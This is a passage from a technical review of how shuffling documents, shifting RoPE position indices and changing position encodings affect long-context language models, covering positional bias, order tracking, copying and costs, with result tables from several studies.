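Tian and colleagues' table has the most direct comparison. At 128,000 tokens, masking scored 6.1 points higher than ordinary text, and cutting and mixing scored 9.1 points higher. The two methods can't be combined, because masking stops the model from attending to the rest of a cut document. Both results make sense if unrelated text harms training only when the model gains nothing by learning to skip it, which is true of ordinary packing but not after cutting.

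The PolicyLong study also trained Olmo 3 7B on Olmo's own long-context data. That model scored 65.4 at 128,000 tokens, 7.3 points below PolicyLong, but no document in Olmo's mixture exceeds 64,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, the gap was only 1.9 points. This comparison is between training datasets, so it provides little evidence about the mask.

### Shifting the numbers and leaving the text

Cutting and mixing chunks puts real text between two related passages, while shifting position indices increases the distance between them without adding text. In *PoSE*, Zhu and colleagues vary the split point and the size of the skip for each 2,048-token training text. They draw the skip from 0 to 14,336 to prepare the model for 16,384 tokens, so over many examples it sees every distance up to the target length.

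After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning with PoSE, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 4.60 on government reports of 16,000 tokens, against 4.59 for a model fine-tuned on full-length texts. An earlier method, RandPos, also trains on short texts, but it draws all 2,048 positions at random from the longer range and sorts them, so even adjacent words have gaps between their positions. Its perplexity on the same test was 15.16. When the target was 32,000 tokens, RandPos had a perplexity above 90 at every length tested, while PoSE stayed below 5. PoSE models also retrieved a five-digit number from anywhere in the longer input at least 90% of the time, whereas the RandPos model's accuracy fell quickly to zero beyond 2,000 tokens.

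Shifted position indices are easier for a model to handle than real distance in one respect, because they add no competing tokens. A PoSE model trained on 2,048-token inputs never has to pick one fact out of 16,000 tokens during training, and attention weights become diluted as the number of competing tokens grows.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Shuffle the Context*, apply the shift to sequences of the full target length, which gives the model both. They call the method RoPE-Perturbed Self-Distillation. Despite the paper's title, the text stays in order. For a sequence of L tokens, they draw a split point s and a skip y of between 1 and L, and give token i the position number

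r(i) = i, if i < s
r(i) = i + y, if i ≥ s

With eight tokens, a split at 5 and a skip of 4, the positions are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 10 and 11. The sixth token is five positions from the fifth, and all other neighbours are still one position apart. In a sequence of 65,536 tokens with a split at 40,000 and a skip of 30,000, a fact 20,000 tokens before token 50,000 is 50,000 positions away from it.

Each training step runs the model twice on the same text, first with the normal positions and then with the shifted ones. The loss has two parts:

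loss = N + λ · KL(p_shifted ‖ p_normal)

N is the usual next-token error in the normal run. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token v:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)]

This second part is zero when the normal and shifted predictions are identical and grows as they differ. Li and colleagues average it over the tokens after the split, since earlier tokens get the same predictions in both runs, and set λ to 1. They treat the normal predictions as fixed when computing it, so it pulls the shifted predictions towards the normal ones and not the reverse.

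They also tried a cyclic version, r(i) = (i + u) mod L, which moves every position forward by u and wraps the last ones round to the start. With eight tokens and u = 3, the positions are 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1 and 2. RoPE then encodes the end of the text as if it came before the beginning, although the causal mask still follows the real order.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B with its context extended from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. In the PoSE row, positions are shifted as in the skip version, but the model trains only on next-token prediction. The last two columns are from HELMET at 64,000 tokens, where "retrieved passages" is the average for answering questions from search results.

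| Training | RULER, 32,000 | RULER, 64,000 | Retrieved passages | HELMET average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.23 | 57.25 | 59.08 | 44.30 |
| Shifted positions alone (PoSE) | 87.20 | 67.47 | 57.22 | 45.65 |
| Self-distillation, skip | 87.87 | 69.29 | 59.12 | 47.88 |
| Self-distillation, cyclic | 87.33 | 71.30 | 58.34 | 46.12 |

The shift accounts for most of the gain on RULER. It added 10.2 points alone, and self-distillation added another 1.8 in the skip version and 3.8 in the cyclic one. Li and colleagues repeated the tests with different random seeds, and the scores varied by only about 0.1 points, but they don't report repeating the training, which could change the scores more.

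The largest improvements were in finding one entry among many similar ones. On one such task, accuracy rose from 31.0% with standard training to 82.6% with the skip version and 88.4% with the cyclic version. But the skip version got worse at following chains of variables. Scores for answering questions from retrieved passages, the closest of these tests to using a chatbot with a search engine, hardly changed. About three quarters of the skip version's gain in the HELMET average came from a reranking task on which the standard model scored 1.5.

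The gains were smaller on Qwen3-4B, which already handled 32,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, its RULER average rose from 67.0 to 68.1 with the skip version, while shifted positions alone lowered it to 65.5. Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the answer's position on one retrieval task. The standard Qwen model had a clear U-shaped curve, and both versions of self-distillation raised accuracy throughout, especially in the middle. This is the only pretraining experiment in this section that measures positional bias directly, and it uses synthetic text.

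On 128,000 tokens, twice the training length, the standard Llama model scored 42.0, the version with only shifted positions 58.2, the skip version 59.4 and the cyclic version 60.9. Practice with larger position numbers could explain the first two gains, since the skip reaches numbers of nearly 128,000. But the cyclic version never uses a number above the training length, so its result suggests that the model also learned to depend less on exact distances.

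### Which disturbances help

Li and colleagues compared several ways of disturbing the second run and stopped training after 200 steps for each. All the results are RULER averages for Llama 3 8B at 64,000 tokens.

| Second run | Score |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 47.9 |
| Normal positions, random noise in the attention scores | 49.6 |
| One split and a random skip | 59.2 |
| All positions multiplied by a random factor from 0.5 to 2 | 53.4 |
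| Large blocks of positions permuted | 46.2 |
| No position information | 29.5 |

Random noise barely helped, so running the model twice doesn't by itself explain the gain. Removing positions greatly reduced performance, and permuting blocks did slightly worse than standard training. Li and colleagues conclude that a useful disturbance changes distances but preserves both local order and the overall direction of the text. Requiring it to preserve overall direction seems too strict, because the cyclic version doesn't and scored highest on RULER. However, the cyclic version swaps just two blocks, so only one pair of neighbours ends up far apart.

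RoPE's formula helps explain why a single shift can be useful. Tokens on the same side of the split stay the same distance apart, so a head that attends to the previous token works as before. For tokens on opposite sides, a skip of 30,000 positions rotates the fastest pair of dimensions by thousands of full circles, which makes its contribution arbitrary. With the base of 8 million that Li and colleagues used for Llama, the slowest pair rotates by less than a hundredth of a radian. Heads match content mostly with the slow pairs, so requiring the same prediction in both runs rewards the model for finding distant text by its content.

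By a rough calculation, the damage grows quickly with the number of cuts. Vakilian and colleagues found that the last 96 tokens of context were enough for at least three quarters of the predictions they studied. A single split in 65,536 tokens disturbs this context for about 0.15% of tokens, and cutting a text into 1,000-token pieces disturbs it for about 10%. RandPos, which gives every token a random position, disturbs it for all of them. Performance in separate experiments followed the same order. One split helped a great deal, 1,000-token pieces helped less than larger ones, and RandPos ruined the model's predictions.

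In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how much word order matters to masked language models, which learn by filling in blanks and have no causal mask. They pretrained models of 125 million parameters on sentences with the words in random order, then fine-tuned them on normal sentences. Average accuracy on sentence-understanding tasks was only 3.3 points below that of a normally pretrained model. The gap was 1.3 points when the shuffling kept runs of up to four words together. On a test of whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, the normally pretrained model scored 94.5%, the model pretrained on fully shuffled words 89.7%, and the one pretrained with four-word runs 94.3%. A model pretrained on normal text without position embeddings scored 57.2%.

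Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that shuffled text still contained local order, which helps explain why positions matter so much to models trained on it. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the fragments of a long word stayed together. Short sentences also often kept some of their original word pairs by chance. The models learned from these remnants to attend to adjacent tokens. On tasks that depend more on sentence structure, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, they scored 8.1 points lower on average than models trained on normal text.

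Reversing text changes its order but keeps neighbouring tokens together. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares reversal with infilling, which cuts a text at two points and moves the middle part to the end, with markers at the joins. To see which changes delay overfitting, the researchers trained a causal model with 150 million parameters repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens. A special token marked whether each text ran forwards or backwards, and all tests used normal text. The lowest validation loss, the error on new text, was 4.015 without changes and 3.910 with half the texts reversed. Infilling half the texts lowered it slightly, to 3.947, but the loss then started rising as early as it did without changes.

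Chen and colleagues attribute the weak result to the infilling format differing too much from normal reading, but it may instead differ too little. Two cuts in a text of at most 2,048 tokens leave almost every prediction unchanged, so repeated passes give the model little that is new, whereas reversal changes every prediction. In a 128,000-token sequence, a few cuts per document are enough to change what the model has to learn, because the missing half of a document may be tens of thousands of tokens away.

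## What training on shuffled input costs

Shuffled training teaches a model that order carries no information. That may be nearly true for retrieved documents, but a ranked list, a log or a chain of reasoning can lose part of its meaning when rearranged. The training also needs computation and labelled data, and any fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks.

### What a ranking is worth

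Figures from Ma and colleagues give a rough idea of how much information a model loses by ignoring search order. The search engine ranked the answer document first for about 40% of their questions, placed it somewhere from second to twentieth for about 45%, and left it out of the top twenty for the rest. That averages about 2.4% for each of the nineteen lower places, so the answer document was about 17 times as likely to be in first place as in an average lower one. If a model finds two equally convincing documents, one in first place and one in an average lower place, the ranking alone should make it 94% confident in the first. A model that has fully learned from shuffled inputs to ignore order would give each 50%. The ranking is weaker evidence than this calculation implies, because a search engine also puts the most misleading documents near the top.

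Lee and colleagues found that the harm depends on whether the ranking carries information. Their penalty for differences between ranked and random order hurt performance on the ranked passages of MS MARCO, but raised the score from 56.5 to 57.9 on a synthetic question set whose order carried no information. One version of their method finds the largest drop between neighbouring search engine scores, leaves the documents above it in place and shuffles the rest. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first two documents would stay in place.

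For smaller models, the benefits of full shuffling seem to outweigh the loss of ranking information, since Ma and colleagues' training improved Qwen2.5-7B even on documents in real search order. But when the input held only the top five documents, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions gained 0.0 and 0.2 points, so a strong model reading a short, well-ranked list has little to gain from shuffled training.

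### Text whose order has meaning

*Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026) uses a storm to argue that some questions need order. Ninety-six hours before the reference time, the storm is a tropical depression. By 48 hours before, it is a Category 2 storm and the forecast covers a port. At 12 hours before, gales are likely and the port restricts ships. The restriction looks justified when the facts appear in this order, but premature when they are reversed. However, each fact includes its time, so a careful reader could recover the order from any arrangement. Shuffling destroys information only when the text doesn't indicate the order, as in a log without timestamps.

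Li and colleagues tested whether their position-shifting method damages a model's ability to track order. In the test, the same key appears several times in a 64,000-token text, each time with a different value, and the model must give the first, second, third or last value. Llama 3 8B scored 44.0 after standard training, 59.4 with the skip version of the method and 42.0 with the cyclic version. The skip version never gives a later token a lower position number, so the mentions keep their order. The cyclic version can reverse that order, which probably explains why it did not improve the score.

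Stories would be a more natural test of a model's memory for order. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compares how well people and models judge the order of 296 pairs of passages from a detective novel. It also tests models on copies of the novel with blocks of four sentences in random order, so they can't use the plot as a clue. Running this test before and after shuffled training would show whether the training weakens that memory.

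Li and colleagues found the largest loss on variable tracking. In this task, the text gives one variable a value, then sets a second equal to the first, a third equal to the second, and so on, with these lines scattered through the input. The model has to list every variable with that value.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, 64,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B, 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.4 | 95.4 |
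| Extra weight on tokens that need distant text | 4.9 | 90.8 |
| Shifted positions alone | 61.4 | 86.8 |
| Self-distillation, skip | 43.9 | 93.1 |
| Self-distillation, cyclic | 67.1 | 78.6 |

All six runs with shifted positions scored below standard training, so some of the loss is probably real. Its size is uncertain, because the skip version did much worse on Llama and the cyclic version did worse on Qwen. Extra token weights, which don't change positions, lowered the Llama score far more than any shift did, so scores on this task may vary a lot between training runs. The task is also a poor test of order, since the answer is the same however the lines are arranged. A model that misses one link in the chain would fail even if it tracked order perfectly.

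### Premises and reasoning steps

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites drops of more than 30% in model performance when the premises of a logic problem no longer appear in the order in which the reasoning uses them, even though their order doesn't affect the answer. Training on shuffled premises had no visible downside in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025), even on problems in their original order. He, He and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 1,000 problems from each of three logic datasets. Adding one copy of each problem with its premises in random order raised average accuracy by 7.8 to 14.4 points on problems in their original order, and by similar amounts on shuffled ones. The advantage remained when they compared models after the same number of training steps.

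*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examines how models can solve mathematical reasoning problems regardless of the order of the rules, while their internal representations still reflect that order.

Shuffling the steps of a written solution is riskier, because a step that uses an earlier result must come after it. He et al. mapped these dependencies and trained on reordered solutions that respected them, which raised average accuracy by about 2 to 3 points on problems in their original order. On shuffled problems from the FOLIO dataset, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 69.2% after training on steps in fully random order, 73.7% after training with no reordering, and 76.9% after training on valid reorderings.

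FOLIO suffered most because its steps depend heavily on each other. He and colleagues measure this by

freedom = number of valid orders / number of all possible orders

If a problem has two independent steps and a third that needs both results, two of the six possible orders are valid, so its freedom (the share of orders that are valid) is 0.33. A strict chain of four steps has one valid order out of 24, a freedom of 0.04. Half of FOLIO's training problems have a freedom below 0.1. In RuleTaker, where 44% of the problems have a freedom above 0.9, random order lowered scores by at most 2.9 points compared with valid reorderings.

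More shuffling did not always help. Shuffling both premises and steps gave lower accuracy than shuffling the steps alone in 15 of 18 comparisons. On RuleTaker, adding shuffled copies of each problem raised accuracy from 77.3% with one copy to 83.5% with three, but accuracy fell to 77.7% with five, a drop that may be due to chance. In another experiment, He and colleagues varied how far the premises moved from their original order, and accuracy differed by up to 18 points between neighbouring settings, with no clear pattern.

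### Consistent but wrong answers

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer loss from training on many copies in *Towards Order Fairness*. They fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 2,000 questions per task. The inputs contained either five documents, one of them relevant, or several worked examples. They trained one version of each model on a single order per question and another on eight random orders. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B. The last column is for a reinforcement learning method that also uses eight orders.

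| Task | One order | Eight orders | Eight orders, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions on documents | 73.7 | 58.1 | 75.4 |
| SearchQA, questions on documents | 58.7 | 56.3 | 62.5 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 22.9 | 14.4 | 23.2 |
| CM17K, mathematics | 15.1 | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| SST2, sentiment of film reviews | 89.5 | 87.6 | 90.6 |

Across all models and tasks, training on eight orders lowered accuracy in 14 of 15 cases. In 12 cases the model became more consistent, giving its most common answer under more of the eight orders. But in all 15, it also repeated the same wrong answer more often.

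Repetition probably caused more of this damage than shuffling did. The models trained on eight orders had eight times as many examples but the same 2,000 answers, and Chu and colleagues adjusted all the parameters, which makes memorising easier. They did not train a model on eight identical copies of each example, which would have separated the two causes. Ma and colleagues used one random order per question and a small adapter, and their models became more accurate.

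The reinforcement learning method supports this reading. The model answers each question under eight orders and gets a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Chu and colleagues then combine two comparisons, where G is the average reward for that question and b is the average over the whole batch:

advantage = α·(G − b) + (1 − α)·(r − G)

The first term is meant to reward stable questions and the second to reward correct answers. But the method uses α = 0.5, so G cancels and the advantage becomes 0.5·(r − b). This favours correct answers under any order, with no separate reward for stability. The method raised accuracy in all 15 cases and consistency in 14, so training on shuffled inputs need not make a model less accurate.

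Models that process both images and text show a similar trade-off. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that changes to a model's structure could make it less sensitive to order but also less accurate. Training the altered model to match the original's predictions restored its accuracy.

### Side effects on other tasks

Ma and colleagues tested their models on the 16 English tasks of LongBench, a bilingual benchmark of long texts, to check whether their method, ExSD, affected performance on other tasks. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B before training, after ExSD, and after training on the dataset's reference answers with the same shuffled inputs.

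| LongBench task | Before | ExSD | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about research papers | 44.2 | 45.7 | 29.3 |
| Code completion | 60.2 | 62.3 | 47.0 |
| Code completion across files | 67.1 | 63.4 | 52.8 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 89.5 | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| Counting distinct passages | 8.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average of all 16 | 48.96 | 47.45 | 44.54 |

Training on the same inputs lowered the average by 1.5 points with ExSD and by 4.4 with reference answers, so the difference comes from the targets. The model trained on reference answers carried their two-word style into other tasks. Its answers about research papers shrank from 7.0 words to 2.2, compared with 7.2 after ExSD. On Vicuna-7B, neither method changed the average significantly, but training on reference answers raised scores on questions with short answers and lowered them on all three summarisation tasks.

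Three tasks whose prompts set their own answer format (TriviaQA, counting passages and classifying questions) account for 1.1 points of ExSD's 1.5-point loss. In the counting task, the trained model answered "1" for 175 of 200 inputs, copying an example from the instructions. The original model mostly guessed numbers from 4 to 10, so training removed little real ability.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74.16 to 74.10 and Vicuna-7B from 49.77 to 49.46, and neither change was significant. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 0.3 points, which was significant.

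Continued pretraining can lower a model's benchmark scores, but shuffling adds little to the drop. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 8B fell from 64.7 to 61.7 on MMLU after standard long-context training, and to 61.2 with the skip version. When Tian and colleagues trained on documents they had cut and mixed, scores on short tasks fell slightly, about as much as after continued training on uncut text. Reordering can do more harm when a model trains on the same text many times. Chen and colleagues trained a small model with the middle of half the texts moved to the end, and by the fortieth pass its error on new text was higher than with ordinary training.

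### Computation, labels and a single template

Shuffling takes almost no computation, but some methods that use it add a lot. ExSD's short training run on Vicuna-7B needed only a consumer-class GPU and 15 GB of memory, and its run on Qwen2.5-7B took 29 minutes on a faster GPU. Pos2Distill and CORD run the model extra times for each update, and training on eight orderings of each input means eight times as many examples.

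In continued pretraining, most of the compute goes to processing long sequences. Using 128 GPUs, Tian and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model in 15 hours (80 GPU-days) and their 72-billion-parameter model in 5.5 days (about 700 GPU-days). Their method cuts the text as the data loads, so ordinary training on sequences of the same length should take about as much compute. Li and colleagues run the model a second time at each step, which makes the step take 1.6 times as long. When they gave standard training the same total time, it improved little and still performed worse than their method.

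Labels are a bigger obstacle for fine-tuning, because the trainer must know which document contains the answer. ExSD also needs enough examples. Training on 392 instead of 2,287 lowered average accuracy by 6.4 points and left accuracy at the first position 6.9 points below the untrained model's.

A model could also learn the fixed format of its training inputs. In ExSD, every input has twenty documents, exactly one of which answers a short factual question. Real searches missed the answer for about 15% of Ma and colleagues' questions, and ExSD doesn't train a model to recognize these cases. Training data can include such cases. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3 3B on ranked and shuffled inputs, its accuracy on questions whose documents lacked the answer rose from 54.8% to 95.8%.

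Skills learned through ExSD carried over to some other tasks. Vicuna-7B's accuracy at looking up one of 50 keys rose from 77.0% to 88.8%, and its score on a task of combining information from many reviews rose by 17.1 points. But the losses on counting passages, and Vicuna-7B's loss on MuSiQue questions, suggest that the transfer has limits.

The table compares the gains and losses from each kind of shuffling. Gains are in points, and the RULER figures are for the longest inputs used in training.

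| What the trainer shuffles | Gain | Loss | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, one order per question (Ma and colleagues) | 5.3 to 11.7 at the worst position, six models | 4.4 and 6.4 at the first position on two Vicuna models; 1.5 on LongBench for Qwen2.5-7B | Must know the answer document |
| Documents or examples, eight orders per question (Chu and colleagues) | More consistent answers in 12 of 15 cases | Lower accuracy in 14 of 15 cases | Eight times the examples |
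| Independent premises (He and colleagues) | 7.8 to 14.4 in original order | None with one copy | Twice the examples |
| Reasoning steps, ignoring dependencies (He and colleagues) | Small and inconsistent | Up to 7.6 against valid reorderings | Written-out solutions |
| Chunks of documents (Tian and colleagues) | 9.1 on RULER against ordinary text | Slight on short tasks; most of the gain if pieces are too small | Long sequences; no attention masks between documents |
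| Position numbers, skip (Li and colleagues) | 12.0 on RULER, Llama 3 8B | 26.5 on variable tracking for Llama, 2.3 for Qwen | 1.6 times the training time |
| Position numbers, cyclic (Li and colleagues) | 14.1 on RULER, Llama 3 8B | 3.3 on variable tracking for Llama, 16.8 for Qwen; 2.0 on recalling order | 1.6 times the training time |

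## Whether changing the position encoding does what shuffling cannot

Shuffled training changes a model's weights but leaves the position encoding and the causal mask unchanged. If either causes part of the bias, changing it may help where shuffling falls short. Researchers have tried this in models that were already trained and in models trained from scratch.

### The tilt that shuffled training leaves

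After shuffled fine-tuning with ExSD, Vicuna-7B's accuracy still rose from the first position to the last. To find out why, Ma and colleagues sorted 1,187 questions into three groups by prompt length, averaging 3,175, 3,378 and 3,595 tokens. In every version of the model, accuracy at the first position fell relative to the last as prompts got longer, by 13.6 points per 1,000 tokens after ExSD and by 15.0 or 24.1 before training, depending on the prompt. These rates are rough because the groups' average lengths span only about 400 tokens.

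Before training, the model's preference for the beginning had hidden this decline. In the shortest prompts, the original model was 5 to 7 points more accurate at the first position than at the last, and ExSD removed that advantage. The tilt was absent with ten documents. A version of Vicuna-7B with a 16,000-token window had a flat accuracy curve with twenty documents and a tilted one with thirty. Qwen2.5-7B did not show this decline as prompts got longer.

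Ma and colleagues then changed only RoPE, keeping the weights, the documents and their order the same. Position numbers normally rise by 1 with each token. The team lowered this step to 0.75 inside the documents, so two document tokens 2,000 places apart count as 1,500 apart. The table gives the results on the development questions. "Spread" is the standard deviation of accuracy over the five positions, and "lookup" is a separate test in which the model copies out the exact value stored under one of 50 keys.

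| Vicuna-7B version | First | Last | Mean | Worst | Spread | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.8 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 51.3 | 5.4 | 78.1 |
| ExSD | 58.4 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 58.4 | 5.4 | 90.6 |
| ExSD, step of 0.75 when the model runs | 67.7 | 67.7 | 66.4 | 63.7 | 1.7 | 73.8 |
| ExSD, documents closer together when the model runs | 72.8 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 50.7 | 8.1 | 94.1 |
| ExSD trained with the step of 0.75 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 67.5 | 65.3 | 2.4 | 78.6 |
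| ExSD trained with documents closer together | 63.7 | 69.9 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 2.3 | 92.6 |

The smaller step flattened the curve, but lookup accuracy fell by 17 points. When the key came first in the list, all 114 errors were the right value with one or two characters missing. Heads that had learned to attend exactly one position back probably caused this. With the smaller step, the previous token is 0.75 positions back and the one before it is 1.5 back, so these heads separate the two less well.

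Moving whole documents closer together avoids this problem. Position numbers still rise by 1 per token within each document, but the documents start three quarters as far apart. If each has 160 tokens, they start 120 positions apart, and the last 40 tokens of one share their numbers with the first 40 of the next. Exact copying still worked, but the already trained model handled the overlap badly and answered fewer questions correctly. Training with ExSD under the new numbering solved this. On the 735 test questions, it cut the spread from 4.1 to 1.9 with no significant change in the mean. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points at the first position and fell by 2.7 at the last.

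Compression did not substitute for shuffling. Ma and colleagues applied the 0.75 step to five models, including the untrained one and one trained on reference answers. In each, it raised accuracy at the first position by 7.5 to 9.3 points but changed average accuracy at the middle positions by less than one point. In the untrained model, this deepened the U-shaped accuracy curve.

### Why models fail to copy text exactly

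Copying a string is a purer test of whether a model can find a particular place in its input, because it requires no knowledge or reasoning. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models in June 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. One kind of string was 95% *a* and 5% *b*. Another started as one random symbol, and each round added another random symbol followed by a copy of the string so far, so 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. The strings were 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. In a third task, the models had to turn 200 to 500 numbers from a simulated measurement, such as that of a swinging pendulum, into a Python list.

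All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings, although every string was far shorter than their context windows. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. Gemini ran with little thinking and DeepSeek and Qwen with none, so the results don't show how well these models copy when they reason at length.

Repetition made copying harder. Wen and colleagues repeated a random block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string had 1,000 symbols, then flipped each symbol with a fixed probability. With a block of 4, 92% of the blocks stay intact at a flip probability of 2%, and 41% at 20%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately when more blocks stayed intact.

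A model can copy by matching context. It takes the last few symbols it has written, finds them in the input, and writes the symbol that came next there. This fails when the same few symbols occur twice. In 0110111, the run 011 is followed by 0 the first time and by 1 the second time.

A model can also copy a string by position, looking up the k-th input symbol to write the k-th output symbol. This is awkward with RoPE because a head can learn to peak at one distance, but the distance needed here changes with the length of the string. If the string has n symbols and three marker tokens separate it from the copy, the symbol the model needs next is always n + 2 places behind the latest token, which is 102 places for a string of 100 symbols and 1,002 for a string of 1,000.

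Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer whose attention scores depend on position only through the distance between tokens can copy every binary string of up to five symbols. This covers RoPE, ALiBi and models with no encoding. Two layers with RoPE can copy every string up to some length, because the first layer can compute each token's position and the second can use it. A deep RoPE model could therefore represent a correct method, but training doesn't produce one.

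In small networks trained only on copying, better training data fixed errors on unfamiliar kinds of string but not on longer strings. Networks trained on uniformly random strings of up to 100 symbols copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on unbalanced ones. Networks trained on unbalanced strings copied all the kinds tested almost perfectly, up to the training length. Beyond that length, all the standard designs failed, whether they used RoPE, ALiBi, no position encoding or a mixture.

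The attention maps of a small RoPE network suggest why. The network attended partly to the marker tokens around the string, which can help it work out positions, and partly to matching context. On strings longer than those in training, the attention to the markers broke down.

### Numbering text by row and column

Wen and colleagues' remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives each token two position numbers. The row number rises by one after every line break, and the column number counts tokens from the start of the line. Half of each attention head's dimension pairs rotate by row number and the other half by column number, so the attention score between two tokens depends on how many rows and columns apart they are.

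If the original string is on one line and the copy on the next, the symbol to retrieve is one row up and a fixed number of columns away, whatever the string's length. In the example with three marker tokens, if two more tokens come before the string and the line break directly follows it, that symbol is one column to the right of the latest token. Networks trained on strings of up to 100 symbols copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times that length with one layer, and at up to 100 times that length with twelve layers.

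To test whether this works in a language model, Wen and colleagues pretrained models on 2,048-token sequences of web text, changing only the position encoding. They then fine-tuned each model on 200,000 examples of copying unbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of such strings copied correctly at each length. "General" is the average score on eight tests of knowledge and common sense.

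| Model (pretraining tokens) | Encoding | General | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters (7 billion) | RoPE | 41.4 | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 40.4 | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |
| 730 million (15 billion) | RoPE | 44.0 | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 45.2 | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| 730 million (100 billion) | RoPE | 46.0 | 99.6 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
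| | 2D-RoPE | 46.2 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 15.8 |
| 1.4 billion (28 billion) | RoPE | 45.9 | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 46.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

RoPE was nearly as good as 2D-RoPE at the lengths used in fine-tuning, but on longer strings its performance fell sharply at every model size. Even the larger Qwen3-8B, which uses RoPE, failed after fine-tuning on the same copying data. On ordinary text, 2D-RoPE was only slightly worse than RoPE, with an error on new text of 2.388 against 2.381 in the longest pretraining run.

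The results on the strings built by repetition are less certain, because the study gives two different figures for the largest 2D-RoPE model at the longest length, 87.3% in one table and 1.8% in another. RoPE scores 0.0% in both tables.

2D-RoPE depends on line breaks, and it lost most of its advantage when another character separated the string from its copy. A variant called Auto-2D-RoPE, which learns from the text where to start a new row, kept the advantage in that test, but Wen and colleagues leave scaling it up to future work. They did not test either version on questions about documents. The study therefore shows that an encoding can give a model dependable access to exact places in distant text, but it does not show that the encoding would flatten the U-shaped curve.

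### Rescaling RoPE head by head

Ma and colleagues' smaller step impaired copying because it compressed positions equally for every head. *Ms-PoE*, the method in *Found in the Middle* (2024), needs no training and compresses positions by a different ratio for each head. While the model reads the input, the method scores how strongly each head responds to position and gives larger ratios to heads with lower scores. Heads that depend on exact positions therefore keep more positional resolution.

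Ma and colleagues tested Ms-PoE on Vicuna-7B and found small gains. With ten documents, mean accuracy rose from 60.9% to 61.3%. Accuracy also varied less by position, falling by 2 to 3 points at the two ends and rising by up to 4 points between them, so accuracy at the worst position rose from 56.4% to 59.8%. On lookup among 50 keys, mean accuracy rose from 77.0% to 80.2%, although accuracy at the fifteenth key fell from 77.8% to 70.4%. ExSD raised accuracy at the worst position two to four times as much on these tests.

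Wu, Du and Peng adjust the fast pairs, which help a head tell neighbouring tokens apart but can reverse its preference between two keys. Their tool ranks tasks by how prone they are to positional insensitivity and to reversals. It weakens the fast pairs or stops them from rotating for the half of tasks where reversals matter relatively more, and strengthens them for the rest. It changes only the heads that matter for the task.

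The best gains were 20 points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 task settings for Qwen and 32 for Llama. But these figures are the best result among several strengths tried on the same questions, and that alone can produce apparent gains. If two useless variants differ from the original model only by chance, the better of them will beat it in up to two-thirds of settings, about the share observed here. Chance is less likely to explain gains of 20 points, though how much less depends on the number of questions in each setting. The figures also cover only the direction the tool chose for each task, so they can't show whether the opposite change would have done worse. A test on fresh questions, with the strength fixed in advance, would be more convincing.

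### Removing the encoding after pretraining

Models without a position encoding can handle unfamiliar distances better than RoPE models, as in Jerad and colleagues' experiments on formal languages, but they predict ordinary text slightly less well. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DroPE, a method designed to combine both advantages. DroPE pretrains a model with RoPE, removes the encoding from every layer, and continues training briefly at the original context length.

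They argue that the encoding matters most early in training. Suppose every token in a sequence is the same. Without an encoding, a head then gives equal weight to all the tokens it can attend to, every position has the same output, and the query and key matrices get no gradient. RoPE makes the weights differ by position. Real tokens differ, but their vectors start out small and nearly alike. A model without an encoding therefore starts close to the identical-token case and is slow to develop heads such as previous-token heads.

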